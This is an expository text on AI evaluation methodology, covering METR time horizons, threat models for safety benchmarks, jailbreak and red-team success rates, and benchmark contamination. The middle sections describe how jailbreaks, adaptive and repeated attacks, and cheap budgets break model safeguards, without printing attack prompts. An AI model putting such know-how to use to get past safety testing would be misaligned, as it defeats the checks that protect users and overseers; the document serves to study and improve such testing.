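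A low correlation between two bias benchmarks doesn't prove that either is bad, because bias may be several different things and each benchmark can measure one of them well. The Apgar score for newborn babies adds up five signs that need not be correlated, and it is still useful. High correlations are ambiguous too, since a generally strong model may do well on everything, and the study did not correct for this. The results are best read as a reason to look again at the items. Anyone developing a new benchmark can do the same check with fairly little work, because Desai and colleagues have published their data, so the developers would only need to run some of the same models on their own items.

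### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a measure whose coverage gaps are unusually well documented and which people still often misread. According to *METR's Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs. METR has people complete most of the tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

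*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted for each model. The curve crosses 50% where log *t* = *a*/*b*, and that value of *t* is the horizon.

METR's chart of these horizons rises steeply, and readers have drawn large conclusions from it. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists cite it as evidence that machines will soon be able to do most of what a skilled human can, and that chief executives have changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes much the same message in screenshots shared on social media. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph".

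In January 2026, METR (2026) published a list of the measure's limitations, written by one of its main creators. Its first correction is that the two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to human labor, not to how long the model can work alone. Models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve.

A two-hour time horizon also does not mean that the model can do every two-hour task. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A follow-up found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the model operates a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, two hours of programming would correspond to between one and three minutes of clicking through an office application.

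A task shorter than the horizon is also not necessarily safe to hand over. The horizon marks a 50% chance of success, and according to the January list, some tasks are worth automating only above 98%. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a manager would need to know how reliably the model does the particular task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third and had mixed results on the rest.

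Generalizing from tasks to jobs requires the largest extrapolation. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to define. None of the tasks described in January required several exchanges with a human. The people whose work was timed for the human baseline were also new to each task, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

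METR's task suite has few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but only from 14 to 31. A March analysis by METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. As a result, the estimate of four hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 95% interval from under two hours to over 20. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

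Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model can therefore progress from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

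METR has since begun to fill some of the gaps. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve exponentially on some capabilities but were weaker on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. But METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

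How much the remaining gaps matter is in dispute. Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI found its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Part of this difference could come from projection errors rather than the coverage gap, because the METR-style figures are projected from the models' scores on another index.

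METR's caveats are specific enough to use, but they are easy to miss. A screenshot of the chart leaves out the questions and answers below it, and "time horizon" sounds like a measure of how long a model can keep working. A label on the chart such as "length of software task, in human time, at 50% success" would appear in screenshots and prevent the most common misreadings.

### Which gaps to report

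Authors only have to state the coverage gaps that would change how a reader uses the score, since a list of everything they did not test could be endless. The January list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, but few people would choose a programming assistant differently because of this.

The bound helps to identify them. Suppose a clinic will adopt the chatbot only if it gives good answers to at least 80% of requests. With conversations at 40% of use, overall performance could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, so the clinic can't decide without knowing about the gap. If conversations made up only 2% of use, the range would be 88.2% to 90.2%, so the clinic's decision would be the same either way and the gap could go in an appendix. In general, a gap can change the decision when the reader's threshold lies between (1 − *u*)*S* and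 (1 − *u*)*S* + *u*.

This test counts all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. If 1% of requests come from people who have taken an overdose, leaving those requests out of the exam can change the average score by at most one point, but a single wrong answer could kill someone. Authors should report a gap like that in the main text, however small its share of requests.

Authors also don't know every reader's threshold, but they can say which uses they had in mind and give *u* and *S* so that readers can do the calculation themselves. If they have no records of use, they can say that *u* is unknown and show the result for a few plausible values. Publishing the full map in an appendix takes little extra work once the authors have drawn it, and lets a reader with an unexpected use, such as a children's hospital, check whether any of the questions apply.

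## Stating where the threat model ends

The bound for coverage gaps weights each untested part of real use by its share of requests. That works for patients, who don't choose their questions to make a chatbot fail, but attackers look for whatever the developers missed. If the chatbot's refusals are weak in a language used in only 0.1% of ordinary messages, that language could account for most successful attacks. A paper on a safety benchmark therefore has to describe the attackers its results cover, as well as the uses.

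Machine-learning researchers borrowed the practice of stating a threat model from computer security. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini and colleagues asked anyone proposing a defense to specify the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Much of the research at the time concerned image classifiers, which an attacker could fool with tiny changes to a picture. A threat model for a chatbot needs the same information and a few more details.

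### The fields of a threat model

In an earlier example, a model refused 98% of 500 plainly worded requests for help with poisoning someone. The authors of that test could describe its threat model like this:

| Field | Entry for the poisoning test |
|---|---|
| Source of harm | An adult who wants to hurt another person |
| Goal | Instructions that a layperson could follow |
| Knowledge | None about how the safeguards work |
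| Access | The public chat window |
| Attempts | One message per request, one response each |
| Adaptation | None, because the authors fixed all messages in advance |
| Safeguards | The developer's usual filters were on |

Harm can come from a person in crisis who asks about self-harm or an AI agent that deletes the wrong files, as well as from an attacker. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu et al., 2025) avoids the word "threat" for what can go wrong with benchmarks because the word implies that somebody is behind the problem. Risk cards, a form proposed in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk et al., 2023), cover who could suffer harm and what actions, access and resources the harm requires, whether or not there is an attacker.

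The goal determines what counts as a success. If a response mentions that a garden plant is toxic, a strict scorer might count it as help with poisoning and a lenient one might not. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides a threat model into a rule for success, a distribution of goals and a set of conditions. The last five rows of the table are conditions. An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the system does what the attacker wants. It can change when any of the three parts changes, even if the model stays the same.

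Authors easily forget to state which safeguards were in place during testing. A company's chatbot may combine a model with filters that check the user's messages and the model's replies. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without any filters, so a good result for the chatbot doesn't apply to the downloaded model. It is also a mistake to test a model with its filters off and report the result as the danger from the public product.

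Whether the attacker adapts matters at least as much. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) announces a new safety index, whose adversarial part tests whether refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques". A good result is evidence of safety against attackers who copy a known technique, but not against those who study one model and develop a technique for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) reports that adaptive attacks have often broken defenses that held against fixed ones.

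### Why a pass proves less than a fail

Let *A* be all the attacks that the threat model allows, *T* the ones that the evaluators tried, and *s*(*a*) the success rate of attack *a*. Since every attack in *T* is also in *A*,

max *s*(*a*) over *T* ≤ max *s*(*a*) over *A*

If evaluators try 20 attacks and the most successful works on 3% of requests, the strongest attack the threat model allows works on at least 3%, and might work on 90%. Trying more attacks can raise the 3% figure but never lower it. The evaluators can therefore write "none of our 20 attacks worked on more than 3% of requests", but not "the model resists 97% of attacks".

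Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, objects that finding no harmful responses is sometimes stronger evidence than finding one. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model gives harmful responses to 1% or 0.5% of prompts. If 520 prompts produce no harmful responses, the odds shift toward the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. If they produce exactly one, the odds still shift toward the lower rate, but only by a factor of about seven.

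A single harmful response in 520 prompts also favors the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to give about five. For rarer harms, one harmful response is stronger evidence than a clean result. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, and the evaluators start with even odds, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%, while one harmful response raises it to about 61%.

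Kaur's comparison concerns how often a model fails on prompts like those in the test. Kaur agrees that a reproduced failure is strong evidence that someone can make the model fail, and that a clean result is almost no evidence that nobody can, however many prompts the evaluators used. Authors should decide which of these claims they are making. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot will give embarrassing answers can learn a lot from a clean test, but a government worried about one determined person learns much less.

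A red team's failure to find a weakness is better evidence that a model is strong if the team was good enough to find one. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of weak models and 10% of strong ones. Its failure to break a new model then multiplies the odds that the model is strong by nine. If the team instead breaks 85% of strong models, the same failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Kaur therefore asks evaluators to run the same attack on a model known to have the weakness and report how often it succeeds, but few developers do this.

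### What repeated attempts do

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 1%, this is about 10% within 10 attempts, 63% within 100 and 95% within 300.

Evaluators can use the same formula to work out what a clean test excludes. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a result would have a 5% chance:

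(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

Zero successes in 300 attempts are compatible with a success rate of about 1% per attempt, which would give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To show with the same confidence that this chance is at most 5%, the evaluators would need about 5,800 attempts without a success.

Some evaluators now state the number of attempts in the name of the measure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the "chance of a break within one attempt" for safeguards against chemical misuse. In November 2026 this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chances within ten attempts would be about 13% and 44%. Readers can calculate this only because they know the published figures are for one attempt.

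Evaluators can also state the attacker's budget in money. FAR.AI, a research organization, reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) the cost of reliably breaking the safeguards of four leading models. Under identical conditions, the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A dollar figure is easier than a percentage to compare with a real attacker's means. But the safeguards that held were tested only against the attacks and budget that FAR.AI used.

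### When attempts are not independent

The formula can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Suppose one of 100 harmful requests always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate on a single attempt is 1%, and after 100 attempts at each request, still only one request has worked. If every request instead worked 1% of the time, about 63 of them would have worked at least once after 100 attempts at each. Both cases have the same single-attempt average, so that average isn't enough to tell them apart.

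Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they tested an older open model, Llama 2, in 49 configurations. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% in most configurations. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries varied much more, because some configurations gave more requests a small chance of succeeding. Authors who care about persistent attackers should therefore measure success at several numbers of attempts instead of extrapolating from one.

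An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts, while one whose account gets suspended after five suspicious messages will do worse, at least until they open another account. The paper can state whether its test allowed for either case.

The test items may also depend on one another. If the 300 failed attempts were ten rewordings each of 30 requests, they would provide less information than attempts at 300 separate requests, because responses to rewordings of the same request tend to be alike. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of rewordings of each request and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 158 independent ones. The upper bound on *p* then rises from about 1% to about 2%, although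 this is an approximation.

If an expert attacks adaptively, sending 100 messages that are each based on the previous reply, the whole sequence counts as one trial, not 100. A second trial requires somebody to start again without using what the expert learned.

Even a careful disclosure can leave it unclear what is being counted. In an example Kaur cites, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that drew a harmful response, about 1.2%, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience. Publishing the number of harmful responses as well would have given them both.

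### Comparing attack success rates

People often use attack success rates from different studies to rank models or attack methods. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this works only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and each rate is a valid measurement of its own quantity.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival. For each request, the researchers drew 392 responses with their own method and had a scoring model pick the most promising one, but they drew only one response with the rival method. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time, so the study's figures don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under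 another.

Extra attempts alone can account for much of an attack's apparent success. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated unmodified requests to Llama 2 up to 50 times, 83% of the requests worked at least once. A large comparison of 17 attack methods had reported 88% for the best of them, with about 50 attempts each. The two teams used different judges of success, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone claiming that a new method is effective should first show that it works more often than repeating the unmodified request.

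The requests may also differ. The comparison of 17 methods used 160 supposedly harmful requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine may be behaving properly, but those answers raise its attack success rate.

Errors by the judge, which is usually another language model, can create differences between equally safe systems. If *α* is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

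*rate* = *TPR* × *α* + *FPR* × (1 − *α*)

where *TPR* is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and *FPR* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two systems that both give in to half of all attacks. If the judge has a *TPR* of 90% and an *FPR* of 30% on one system, the measured rate is 60%. If it has 76% and 16% on the other, the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, so its overall accuracy gives no warning of the problem.

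Readers can check for these problems if a paper reports the number of attempts per request, the rule for combining them, the requests or a description of them, and the judge's error rates on each system. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often defined the success rate ambiguously and often left its calculation out of the accompanying code. Without these details, it is safest to compare only systems within the same study, though even that comparison depends on the judge.

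### AILuminate and its jailbreak benchmark

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and researchers. Version 1.0 (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*) tests whether general-purpose chatbots give unacceptable responses in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to specialized advice. The official test has 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 per category.

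The prompts represent "naive" users, who ask for harmful material directly, and "knowledgeable" users, who have a basic understanding of AI safety and might, for example, claim to be researchers. Ghosh and colleagues exclude expert attackers and say that an expert who adapted to a specific model would get "a substantially higher unsafe rate." They don't estimate how much higher the rate would be for any graded system, but they describe a preliminary study in which a tool that adjusted its prompts to the target raised the prompts' effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

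They also exclude long conversations, bias and environmental harm. The original prompts were in American English and followed US cultural norms. MLCommons has since added French. Its page on the benchmark lists Chinese as available in one place and still in development in another.

In the specialized advice category, a response with medical advice passes if it includes a suitable disclaimer, whether or not the advice is correct. This would matter to the clinic in the earlier examples, because a chatbot could get a good grade for health advice while regularly recommending the wrong treatment. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark doesn't test.

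Every grade except "Excellent" is relative to a reference system. "Good", for example, means that a system gave between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable responses as the reference. The reference comes from small, fairly open models that score well on the test, so the same grade may mean a lower rate of unacceptable responses in a later year. "Excellent" has a fixed threshold of at most 0.1% unacceptable responses. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of producing one, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one. Ghosh and colleagues warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

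MLCommons covers some of the missing attackers in a separate benchmark of jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to get around a system's safety rules. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes the draft version 0.5, which applies publicly known attacks to each of 1,200 AILuminate prompts and compares the results with those for the original prompts. The paper calls the drop in the share of acceptable responses the Resilience Gap.

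| | Safety benchmark v1.0 | Jailbreak benchmark v0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Naive or with basic knowledge | Uses publicly known jailbreaks |
| Adapts to the system | No | No |
| Conversation | One message | One message |
| Input | Text | Text, or text with an image |
| Result | Grade for each named system | Anonymous grades for open models |

Of 39 text systems, 35 got a lower grade under attack, 29 of them by one level and six by two. On average, the share of acceptable responses fell from about 80% to 60%. A good safety grade is therefore weak evidence that a system resists even known jailbreaks, at least for open models.

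The lower figure is still not a worst case, because Goel and colleagues give every tactic equal weight, and they note that the less effective tactics dampen the effect of the best ones. The score corresponds to an attacker who picks tactics at random, but a real attacker would soon drop the ones that don't work. Goel and colleagues also state that the benchmark doesn't assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

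The judge's errors make the size of the gap somewhat uncertain. On 921 items with known answers, the judge wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable responses and missed 17.1% of unacceptable ones. Its false-positive rate was almost certainly lower on the original prompts, because it flagged only about 20% of all responses to them. Either the judge wrongly flags more acceptable responses when a prompt contains an attack, or the 921 items were unusually hard. In the first case, part of the 20-point gap comes from the judge. Goel and colleagues used the same judge for both tests to make them comparable, but the comparison is fair only if the judge's error rates are also the same. They acknowledge that the judge is not yet accurate enough for a finished benchmark.

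### A bounded claim about misuse

Some evaluators test the people who might misuse a model, rather than testing the model alone with prompts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. About 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed a core set of tasks, and the difference was not significant.

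A laboratory trial tests whether good answers from a model lead to successful lab work, which a written biology quiz doesn't. But the result applies only to novices. Trained biologists may already have the manual skills that novices lack and need help only with a difficult decision, so the same model could help them more. The trial also doesn't cover experienced teams, people with much more time, or the stronger models released since mid-2025.

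The null result is also statistically uncertain, because only about nine people completed the core tasks. A rough 95% interval for the models' effect on the completion rate runs from a decrease of nine percentage points to an increase of six, so the trial can't rule out that the models nearly doubled the rate. The group with models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was significant.

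An accurate summary is that mid-2025 models gave novices no large, measurable advantage in completing these tasks. The broader claim that AI doesn't help people misuse biology would need evidence about other people, other tasks and newer models. STREAM, a reporting standard for such evaluations, is meant to get developers to include details of this kind in their reports.

### Whether naming exclusions helps attackers

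Researchers may worry that listing what a benchmark excludes will help attackers. Someone who reads "We did not test requests in Polish" might try Polish. Because of this risk, Goel and colleagues do not publish the attacks they used or name the papers they took them from. They describe the attacks privately to the owners of the systems they tested. This follows the custom of coordinated disclosure in computer security, where researchers report a weakness to the owner first and publish it after a fixed period, typically 30, 60 or 90 days.

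Yet MLCommons publishes a good deal about the threat model. In its answers to common questions, it names four broad families of attack and says the test covers only single messages in English. Nobody could carry out an attack with this information, but a bank choosing a chatbot for French customers would know it needs another test. Authors can likewise publish the attacker's access, number of attempts and budget without giving away a technique.

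The case for disclosing untested areas is strong. An attacker can find out in a minute whether a request works in Polish, while a hospital that relies on the score is unlikely to try. An untested area also isn't necessarily weak, so an attacker learns little from the list. Disclosure is riskier when the authors left out an attack because it always worked and the developer hasn't fixed the problem, since even naming the type of attack might help someone find it. The authors can tell the developer first and, in the meantime, publish only that the score excludes at least one known weakness.

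If attacks are kept secret, readers can't judge how strong they were. Kaur's check on a model with a known weakness would help, since a statement such as "the same attacks broke an unprotected model in 90% of cases" shows their strength without revealing how they work. A severity rating could do something similar. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they apply and how easy they are to use.

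Benchmark developers can also show how broad their attacks were. MLCommons (2026) has published a method that sorts single-message attacks by how they work and puts each in exactly one category. It argues that organizations using informal collections of attacks end up testing different things and can't justify their claims of coverage to auditors. With agreed categories, developers could draw a coverage map for attacks, like the one for patients' requests, and publish the number of attacks in each category, including any with none, while keeping the attacks private.

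## How contamination raises a score

Contamination affects the items a benchmark includes, unlike coverage gaps and untested attackers, which are things it leaves out. The answers to those items can reach the model by several routes. Benchmark developers often respond to leaked questions by keeping the next set private, but this blocks only one route.

### Five routes to the answers

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination by the precaution that fails to stop it. They end up with five types:

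| What reaches the model | Example | Does keeping the items private help? |
|---|---|---|
| The item itself (direct) | A website publishes an exam question with its answer, and the page ends up in the training data | Yes, as long as they stay private |
| The source document (derivative) | A genetics test draws on published case reports, which the model has read | No, the reports are already public |
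| The outcome, known later (temporal) | A question asks which gene will turn out to cause a disease, and the training data include the discovery | No, the discovery is public |
| An over-represented pattern (distributional) | A new mathematics problem follows a template that the model has seen thousands of times | No, other problems share the template |
| Answers found during the run (acquired) | A model with web access searches for the question and finds the answer key | Only partly |

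Keeping a test set private makes it harder for a model to find the items by searching. But the model can still search for the documents the items were based on, or come across an answer that somebody left in the test environment. If the items leak, the model can search for them too. Evaluators who test a company's model on the company's servers have to send the company the questions, so the set stays private only if the company doesn't train on them.

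A reworded or translated copy of a test item also counts as the item itself. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, to GPT-4's scores.

Whether information counts as contamination depends on what the authors claim the test measures. If the genetics test is meant to show that a model knows the published literature, remembering the case reports is the ability being tested. But if it is meant to show that a model can diagnose a new patient, the same memory makes the score too high. Authors therefore need to define the construct before they can say what contaminates it.

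The over-represented pattern is the hardest type to separate from real ability. In medical exam questions, a pigeon breeder with a cough usually has one particular lung disease. A model could learn this association and then miss the disease in a patient who doesn't mention pigeons. Angulo and colleagues suggest that authors choose in advance some changes that shouldn't matter, such as new names and numbers, and report scores with and without them. In earlier work they cite, models that did well on newly written word problems often failed after changes like these.

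### The size of the increase

Let *c* be the share of items to which the model was exposed, *q* its accuracy on those items and *p* its accuracy on the clean ones. Its score is the weighted average

*score* = (1 − *c*)*p* + *cq* = *p* + *c*(*q* − *p*)

Without the leak it would have scored *p*, so contamination raises the score by *c*(*q* − *p*). If a model was exposed to 20% of the items and gets 95% of these right, compared with 60% of the clean ones, its score is

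0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%

which is seven points too high. The estimate of two points for the medical exam came from the same formula, with *q* at 98% and *p* at 88%.

Since *q* can't be above 100%, the increase is at most *c*(1 − *p*). That is eight points for this model but only two for a model that gets 90% of the clean items right, so the same leak can help a weak model more than a strong one.

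If the exposed items are easier than the clean ones, and the model would have got 75% of them right anyway, then the leak added only 0.2 × (95 − 75) = 4 points. The other three points of the apparent increase come from the easier questions. To calculate the leak's effect, authors need to know how the model would have done on the exposed items without exposure, which they can rarely observe.

The share *c* is also uncertain, and an estimate of *c* doesn't provide an estimate of *q*. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports a web search for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The search found 13.8% of them online with their answers. The paper estimates that this added four points to the models' scores, by multiplying the 13.8% by the accuracy and by a fixed factor of 0.4. With an accuracy of 74%, this assumes a gap of about 30 points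 between *q* and *p*. The search didn't measure that gap, so the four-point estimate depends on an untested assumption.

### Experiments that control the exposure

Researchers can estimate the gap by writing new questions that resemble the old ones. In 2024, researchers did this for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and called the new set GSM1k. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about as well on both sets. This comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, which is difficult to ensure, as the rebuilt version of ImageNet showed.

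Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing what a model sees in training. In an experiment from October 2025, researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on different sets of worked solutions. One copy was trained on 15,000 clean examples. Another was trained on 10,000 clean examples and three repetitions of every question in six mathematics and science benchmarks. The first copy averaged 42.47% on the six benchmarks, and the second averaged 53.27%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.18%, but the contaminated copy beat it on two of the six.

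Here *c* was 100%, so *q* was about 53%. The contaminated model got nearly half the questions wrong after training on all of them. On one benchmark, a 40-question competition, it scored 77.5%, the same as the clean copy. One likely reason is that another AI model wrote the solutions and failed to solve about 14% of the questions on average.

The contaminated copy may also have benefited from practicing benchmark-style questions, apart from learning particular answers. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, controlled for this effect by testing the same tasks with and without exposure to the answers. Each of the 2,048 tasks offered four values to insert into a short program, and only one made the program pass every check. The right value depended on an entry in an invented registry, so nobody could work it out from the task alone. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the registry entries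 for a different half of the tasks. For every task, only one version had seen the answer, but both had received the same amount of training.

| Model | Program | Not exposed | Exposed | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database query | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database query | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 |

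Guessing among four values would give 25%, so the unexposed versions were guessing. The exposed versions did better in all four cases, and each 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. They had seen every entry 64 times in training but picked the right value at most 36% of the time. If such items made up a fifth of a benchmark, the largest of these effects would add only about two points to the score.

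Other authors can't use these figures to correct their own scores. Gemma gained over three times as much as Mistral on database queries but less on Python, so the effect depends on the model and the task. Singh also trained the models on the entries in a short extra round, whereas a benchmark on the web is scattered through a vast amount of other text. Singh trained each version only once, so the intervals don't include chance differences between runs.

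Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, more closely reproduced how test items leak into training data from the web. They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between zero and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. Models trained with up to ten copies did about as badly as models trained with none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to almost the maximum.

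The threshold of 100 copies probably doesn't apply to large models. The biggest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters, and 100 copies of the test set would be about 2% of its training text, compared with about 20% of the smallest model's. A leaked benchmark would normally be a far smaller share of a leading model's training text. Schaeffer and colleagues found that adding fresh text weakened the effect of the leak, and they warn that the thresholds may shift with scale. But a large model may also need fewer repetitions to learn an answer.

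### Exposure and memorization

Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, and the contaminated models' scores fell to almost zero. These models had memorized the solutions word for word. Their scores also fell sharply when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. Heavily contaminated models' scores dropped by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong word could disrupt the rest of a memorized solution.

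For Singh, by contrast, rewording the tasks barely changed the effect of exposure, which stayed between 3.21 and 10.31 points. When Singh also renamed the parts of the database or the data fields, between 2.80 and 5.60 points remained. The models had learned which value belonged to which registry entry. That still helped in a reworded task, and a short fact like this is easier to apply to a new question than a page of mathematics.

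Exposure to benchmark questions can also teach a model a method for answering them. In another part of the October 2025 experiment, the researchers took models that could already reason and trained them on half the questions in each benchmark. The models' confidence in their answers rose about equally on the half they had seen and the half they hadn't. The researchers suggest that the models had learned knowledge and ways of reasoning that also applied to similar questions. Some of the improvement may therefore be real ability, at least on questions of the same kind.

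A model can therefore gain from a leak without being able to recite any item, so tests for recitation miss some of these gains. A model can also be trained on an item and gain nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues found that after training on even one copy of the test set, most of their models assigned higher probability to the correct solutions than the researchers estimated any amount of clean training would produce, yet the scores hardly changed. Finding an item in the training data shows that it counts toward *c*, but the increase in score also depends on *q* − *p*.

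### Changes in the ranking

Contamination can rank a weaker model above a stronger one if it affects them unequally. Suppose a second model gets 65% of clean items right and has seen none of the leaked ones. It scores 65%, below the 67% of the weaker, contaminated model from the earlier example.

If both models had been exposed to the same 20% of the items and got 95% of these right, the stronger one would score 71% and the weaker one 67%. The leak would shrink the lead from five points to four without changing the order. But two models can learn different amounts from the same leak. In the October 2025 experiment, the researchers gave the same contaminated training to two small reasoning models from DeepSeek, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama model's average rose from 48.4% to 60.1% and the Qwen model's from 54.4% to 57.1%, so the Llama model went from six points behind to three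 points ahead.

The evidence for the same effect in models that companies have released is weaker. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, rewording 100 MMLU questions moved GPT-4o from fourth to second among six models. Its accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7%, while that of Llama 3.3 fell from 77.1% to 63.5%. One would expect this if Llama had relied more on familiar wording. However, GPT-4o wrote the new versions, so they may have suited it. With 100 questions, each score also has a standard error of almost five points, so some of the reordering could be due to chance.

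### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Each of its 500 tasks contains a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code from before the project's programmers fixed the problem. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and removed those that seemed unfair or unclear.

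OpenAI's launch post stated the benchmark's main limitation, which was that models trained on internet text were likely to be contaminated because the tasks came from public code repositories. It also advised using other evaluations alongside the benchmark, which covered only a narrow range of abilities. The post implied that contamination would raise scores, but it didn't estimate how many tasks were affected or how much scores might rise. Companies went on to use the benchmark as a standard measure of progress in coding.

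By February 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests, which lower scores, and leaked solutions, which raise them.

Faulty tests make scores too low. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one of these, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem report, so a model that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for features not mentioned in the report.

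The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that a strong model found hard. But 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave little room for real improvement.

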